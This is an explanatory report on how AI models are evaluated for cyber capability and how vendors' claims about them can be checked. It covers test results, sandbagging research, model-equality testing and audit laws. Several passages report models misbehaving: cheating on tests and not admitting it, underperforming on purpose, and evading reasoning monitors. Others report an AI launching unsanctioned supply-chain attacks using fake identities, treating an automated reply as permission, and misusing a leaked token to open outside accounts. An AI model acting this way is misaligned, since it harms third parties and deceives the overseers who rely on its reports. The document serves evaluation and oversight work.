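GPT-6 Astra, the September model, also succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With a limit of 24 hours or $200 per run, a typical GPT-6 Astra run would have counted as a failure.

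AISI thinks the models' real capabilities probably exceed these results, because it gave them no internet access or human help and could have used better scaffolding. But other conditions made the task easier than it should have been. A faulty router setting let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into an outer machine. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection for technical reasons, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack.

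The result is therefore a lower bound only for this network as it stood, not for the one AISI meant to build or for a company with a good security team. Irregular's tests give some reason for caution about extending it to such a company. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection) and Sol scored 51%, although Astra was ahead on the other types of task.

OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair point about what subscribers can do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but it does not weaken the finding about the model's underlying capability.

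Cheating can also undermine a lower bound. A model may appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting a mistake in the test, such as an answer left where the model could read it. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating had tried it, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore have to examine successes as well as failures.

### Deliberate underperformance

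A low score can mean that a model refused, lacked the skill or had too little help. It can also mean that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately making mistakes that look like those of a weaker model. A model might sandbag because someone trained or instructed it to, or because it worked out that a high score would lead to restrictions.

In 2024 researchers deliberately built models that hid an ability, to find out whether evaluators could recover it. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) prompted leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password.

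In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied how to recover hidden abilities. They trained each model to imitate a weaker one when a password was missing, then tried to restore its full performance without the password. Further training on a few good examples of the task was often enough. Training on one skill could also unlock others, even those locked with a different password. When the researchers had no examples and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, often worked too.

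These results were encouraging because an evaluator who can retrain a model does not need to know the password, or even that there is one. But good examples may be unavailable for the tasks that matter most. If a model can write exploits that no human expert could, no expert can write training examples that match its full ability. The models had also learned to underperform from simple training and were not trying to resist the researchers, whereas a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might.

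In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to pick them out from ordinary models but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on a model's answers failed when the model imitated a weaker one well. Further training restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

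An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need proof of sandbagging. Training the model on the task and then testing it again gives a better estimate of its capability, whether the first score was low because of sandbagging or poor elicitation. Proof matters more when the evaluator needs to know whether the model can be trusted.

Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, but this works only if the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI found in 2026 that Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning, although mostly in tests that told it to do so, and perhaps only on tasks that need little reasoning. In AISI's work on cheating, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. A transcript with no sign of sandbagging is therefore only weak evidence of full effort.

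### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Safeguards-off tests usually measure whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. They do not show whether it would attack something without being asked. AISI examined that question in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust, for example by slipping malicious code into a program they use.

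AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the institute gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the assigned task. Astra then proposed attacking targets outside the scope of the test. In some runs it created false identities, used them to win a software reviewer's trust with harmless contributions, and got malicious code accepted.

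Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a successful attack of this kind. Sol's rate was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never succeeded. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

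These percentages reflect both how often a model tries an attack and how often it succeeds. As a hypothetical example, if Sol had tried in 63% of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those, while Astra had tried in 36.5% and succeeded in four-fifths, the results would exactly match the published rates, even though Sol would be more inclined to attack. However, AISI also found that Astra carried out various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so the difference is probably not just a matter of skill. Counting the runs in which each model began an attack would better separate inclination from skill.

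Astra was more careful than the older models in one respect, since it often asked for permission first and they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's honeypot test had ranked the two models the other way round, with Sol going after off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The tests offered different temptations. OpenAI had modelled its test on the Hugging Face incident, and training may have made Astra avoid attacks of that kind but not others. AISI said the main limitation of its own result was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

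The finding also matters for trusted access. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so a developer that lifts the cyber filters for a trusted customer may also remove a check on what the model does unasked. OpenAI runs a separate monitor on Astra that looks for unauthorised actions and can stop them, which should partly make up for the missing check.

Safeguards-off tests have caused incidents. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. OpenAI reported that AISI had given the models internet access so they could fetch tools as a real attacker would, but had not explicitly told them how they were allowed to use it. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned events, two involving Sol. In one, Sol used a login token left exposed by another developer's model and opened accounts with outside companies. The same month, a faulty set-up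 at Irregular gave OpenAI models internet access during a test. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site.

Running a test without internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, prevents most accidents of this kind. It also removes tools that a real attacker would have, so the test may understate what the model can do.

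## Checking a vendor's account from outside

Only the developer of a closed model, or an evaluator it gives access to, can run the model with every safeguard off. Everyone else has to judge the developer's account from its products' answers. Those answers can still provide evidence about whether two products share the same weights, as Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do.

### Testing whether two products share a model

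A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so it can give many different answers to the same prompt. Over hundreds of answers, though, each model has its own pattern of wording. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used these patterns to check whether companies hosting Meta's open-weight Llama models were serving the weights Meta had released. The same method can compare two products from one vendor.

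1. Choose some harmless prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, in five languages, and asked for a continuation.
2. Send the prompts to both products many times, with the same settings. Gao and colleagues collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, or 250 in total, each up to 50 tokens long.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
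4. Calculate the distance between the products: average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two products, recalculate the distance, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, conclude that the products answer differently.

Suppose two answers from the same product match at 12 positions on average. If an answer from A and an answer from B also match at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

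The 5% limit means that when two products have exactly the same pattern of answers, the test will wrongly report a difference about one time in 20. The chance of detecting a real difference, known as the test's power, depends on how large the difference is and how many answers the tester collects. With ten answers per prompt, median power was 77.4% against changes such as storing the weights less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to the text. Power was much lower for distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

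Gao and colleagues also compared 13 models with each other and detected every swap in every trial, except for some pairs within the Llama family, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, where the detection rate fell to about 75%. After only 42 steps of further training on computer code, a Llama model's answers to the unrelated Wikipedia prompts had changed enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time. A model as heavily retrained as GPT-5.6-Cyber should therefore differ detectably from Sol even on harmless prompts.

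In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services with a stricter 1% limit, and 11 failed. No audit cost more than a dollar. At Fable's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 250 answers of 50 tokens each would cost about 63 cents, plus the cost of the prompts and any reasoning. Access is a bigger obstacle than cost, because anyone can buy Fable but only an approved customer can send the same prompts to Mythos.

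A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since two different models may be hard to tell apart. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, cautions that a pass does not certify that a service is faithful. A pass covers only the samples the tester collected.

### What can mislead the test

Two products can share every weight and still answer differently. One may have a longer system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before the user's request. It may also choose words more randomly, avoid repetition more strongly or do its arithmetic at lower precision. Using more computing power on each answer, as GPT-5.5 Pro does, could change the pattern of answers too.

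Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, an entirely different model. But Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the original's, which a change in sampling settings could explain. A mismatch between two products therefore doesn't show that their weights differ.

*API-TAIL* (2026) examines this problem in 26 services that appeared to serve the advertised model honestly. The researchers had previously found that even a model developer's own service discouraged repetition more than usual. When they adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate such ordinary choices, the test could no longer detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model.

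One audit method measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, corrects for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look unusual. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any honest service. In 13 of 16 settings, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. But the auditor needs a copy of the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use the method on Fable or Sol.

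Routing can also hide a real difference. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues mixed a large Llama model's answers with those of a lower-precision copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it usually missed the lower-precision copy even without mixing, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported for the same kind of change. Cai and colleagues add that a provider could recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Prompts are harder to recognise when they come from the auditor's ordinary work.

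Asking a model for its name is even less useful. Cai and colleagues changed models' answers by adding a system prompt that gave them another identity, and the models could rarely give their own size or numerical precision.

Newer tests examine more than wording. *KBF* (2026) asks two services factual questions near the limit of what a model knows and compares their answers, so it works on closed models. In the researchers' trials, it detected all 155 substitutions, never wrongly rejected a service compared with itself, and tolerated changes to the software around the model. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools two models choose for a task, and it distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested.

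These methods might give different results for a retrained version. Security training doesn't necessarily change what a model knows about general subjects, so Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber could match on factual recall but differ in their wording or choice of tools. This would suggest that the models share an ancestor but have different weights.

Log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token was, would allow a more precise comparison if both products returned them. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic's returned none. The values also vary slightly with hardware and software, so even identical weights will not give exactly matching values.

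Most of this research concerns resellers, whose services can be compared with the developer's own as a trustworthy reference. When the developer makes the claim about two of its own products, it controls both sides of the comparison.

### Why flagged prompts are different

A match on Wikipedia extracts doesn't show whether two products also match on requests that trigger a filter. If a tester sent exploit requests to Fable and Mythos, Opus 4.8 would answer many of those sent to Fable, and the test would find a difference even though Fable and Mythos have the same weights. If both products returned the same stock refusal, the test would find a match even if the models behind them were unrelated.

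Testing with harmless prompts can also miss a change that affects only certain subjects. Fable, for example, launched with a hidden safeguard on AI-development work, but comparing it with Mythos on encyclopaedia text would probably have shown a perfect match.

Long conversations are also harder to test, because a model that takes over partway reads what the earlier model wrote. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that a reseller could hide a substitution by switching late and leaving the original model's text in the conversation. A fallback from Fable to Opus can create the same conditions without any deception. A tester should therefore start a new conversation for each prompt and record any notice of a switch.

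### Separating the filters from the training

To find out why one version completes fewer tasks than another, an evaluator has to change the weights and the filters separately, since even a perfect identity test would not explain the difference. The evaluator should give each set of weights the same tasks, once with the filters on and once with them off, using the same tools, token budget and type of account. Fallback should be off so that no other model's work counts. For each combination, the evaluator records how many tasks the model attempted and how many it completed correctly.

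OpenAI's August completion rates fill half of such a table for GPT-5.6.

| Weights | Filters on | Filters off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Sol retrained only to refuse less | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Not published | 95.0%, with Daybreak Red access |

OpenAI did not say whether any filter remained active in the Daybreak Red test, so the last figure may not be a true filters-off result. If it is, the filters seem to matter little, because the change of weights accounts for 93 of the 93.5 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores.

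The missing score for GPT-5.6-Cyber with filters on could reverse that conclusion. If it were 5%, retraining Sol with the filters in place would have added only 3.5 points, and removing the filters would have added the other 90. If it were 90%, retraining would have added 88.5 points and removing the filters 5. The total gap is 93.5 points in either case, but the share due to the filters depends on which model they surround. They add little around Sol, because its own refusals stop almost everything. The missing score would also help show how well the filters protect against someone who has got past those refusals.

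Sol's half-point difference may be due to chance. OpenAI did not publish the number of requests. If each setting were tested on a separate sample of requests, an evaluator would need about 11,000 per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.5% and 2.0%. Testing both settings on the same requests could reduce that number considerably.

The middle row of the table would help an evaluator separate willingness from skill. If a version of Sol trained only to refuse less attempted the same tasks as GPT-5.6-Cyber but completed fewer, GPT-5.6-Cyber's skill training would probably explain the difference. The evaluator would also have to check that the exploits worked.

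Vendors can publish more of the table. Anthropic's October results for Opus 5.5 covered one set of weights under several filter settings, though only on one benchmark.

### Proof from the hardware

The strongest evidence that two products share weights would come from the computers running them. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that protects the software and data inside it from interference, even by the computer's owner. In a process called attestation, the processor can calculate a hash (a short code that changes if any part of a file changes) of the files it has loaded, then sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in.

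If Fable and Mythos both ran this way, customers could compare the signed hashes of the two models' weights. Matching hashes would confirm Anthropic's claim without revealing the weights. Comparing hashes would also be more reliable than comparing answers, because hashes don't depend on system prompts or sampling settings.

Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a small Llama model running on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at a time, the delay before the first token rose by 16%, but total text output fell by less than 3%. That is a modest slowdown for a busy service. The largest commercial models run across many processors, however, so the effect could be different for them.

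Customers would still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the developer would have to adopt the system. Cai and colleagues note that outsiders also need open software components and a way to verify the hashes. Attesting to the weights alone would not cover a filter or router on another machine. A different hash would not prove that the model is meaningfully different, since storing the same model at lower precision changes the file and therefore its hash.

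Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a network with 68 million weights, far fewer than a modern chatbot has.

### What evaluators and auditors could see

Someone working inside the company could check most of this without special hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit outside evaluators, but how useful they are will depend on the records they can see. An evaluator could confirm that two products share a model by comparing hashes of the files each one loads. Checking the rest of the vendor's account would require the system prompts, the routing rules, the logs of blocks and fallbacks, and permission to run each version with its filters off.

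An evaluator with this access could also check whether published tests were run on the same model as the one on sale. For example, OpenAI said that the UK AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing that version's weights with the public version's would show whether OpenAI had since changed the model itself or only the safeguards around it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, also promises outside scrutiny. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its commitment to have an external auditor or evaluator assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

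That should cover filters such as Fable's, and perhaps a company's methods for measuring capability. It does not clearly cover whether two products have the same weights or whether a published benchmark comparison is fair. The commitment also does not specify which records and model versions the auditor may examine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common testing method or auditor, so an audit of OpenAI and an audit of Anthropic might not be comparable.

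Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, the law will require annual independent audits for developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer must give auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. It cannot make their payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

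The audit's purpose limits what this access can achieve. An auditor will assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which does not specifically address whether a restricted and a public version share weights. If the developer's published safety documents relied on the claim that they do, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the evidence. Otherwise, the developer could argue that the weight files and routing logs are not reasonably necessary for the audit.

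The public will see only a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer must also send redacted copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, although the developer must keep it while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

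The proposed FRONTIER Act would give auditors stronger powers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The federal government would license verifiers for the very largest developers, and these verifiers would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. Continuous access would suit products whose filters change between annual audits, as Fable's biology filter did two months after launch.

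### What a system card should state

SB 315 also requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says a system card can serve as this report if it includes the required items. These are mostly basic, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must add machine-readable summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them.

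A card could meet all these requirements and still leave readers unable to tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it. To make that clear, a developer should publish the following for each version it sells or tests.

| Information | What it would help a reader establish |
|---|---|
| A hash or other fixed identifier for the weights, and the products that share them | Whether two products are the same model |
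| The base model and the purpose of any further training, with refusals and skills listed separately | Whether the developer tried to change willingness, skill or both |
| The filters active in each field, including any that users cannot see | Which results the filters may have changed |
| The fallback model and its share of the answers in each test | Whose ability a score measures |
| The number of tasks attempted, refused by the model, stopped by a filter and completed correctly | Whether a low score comes from refusals or failures |
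| Results on the tasks that both versions attempted | Whether one version is more skilled |
| The tools, reasoning setting, and limits on turns and tokens | Whether the versions had equal conditions |
| The access tier and the date of the tested version | Which customers, if any, could reproduce the result |

Most of these items reveal little sensitive information. A hash does not reveal the weights, and an attacker could not use counts of refusals to work out how to avoid them. Detailed filter rules might help an attacker do that, so a developer could reasonably show those only to an auditor. SB 315 already allows redactions for cybersecurity if the developer describes and justifies them.

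OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026 and promised to publish its system card later, so the first customers had to choose between it and Sol without the fuller results. If SB 315 treats such a retrained version as "substantially modified", the required report will have to appear by the day of release. The summaries by Latham & Watkins and Morrison Foerster do not make clear how much retraining would qualify.
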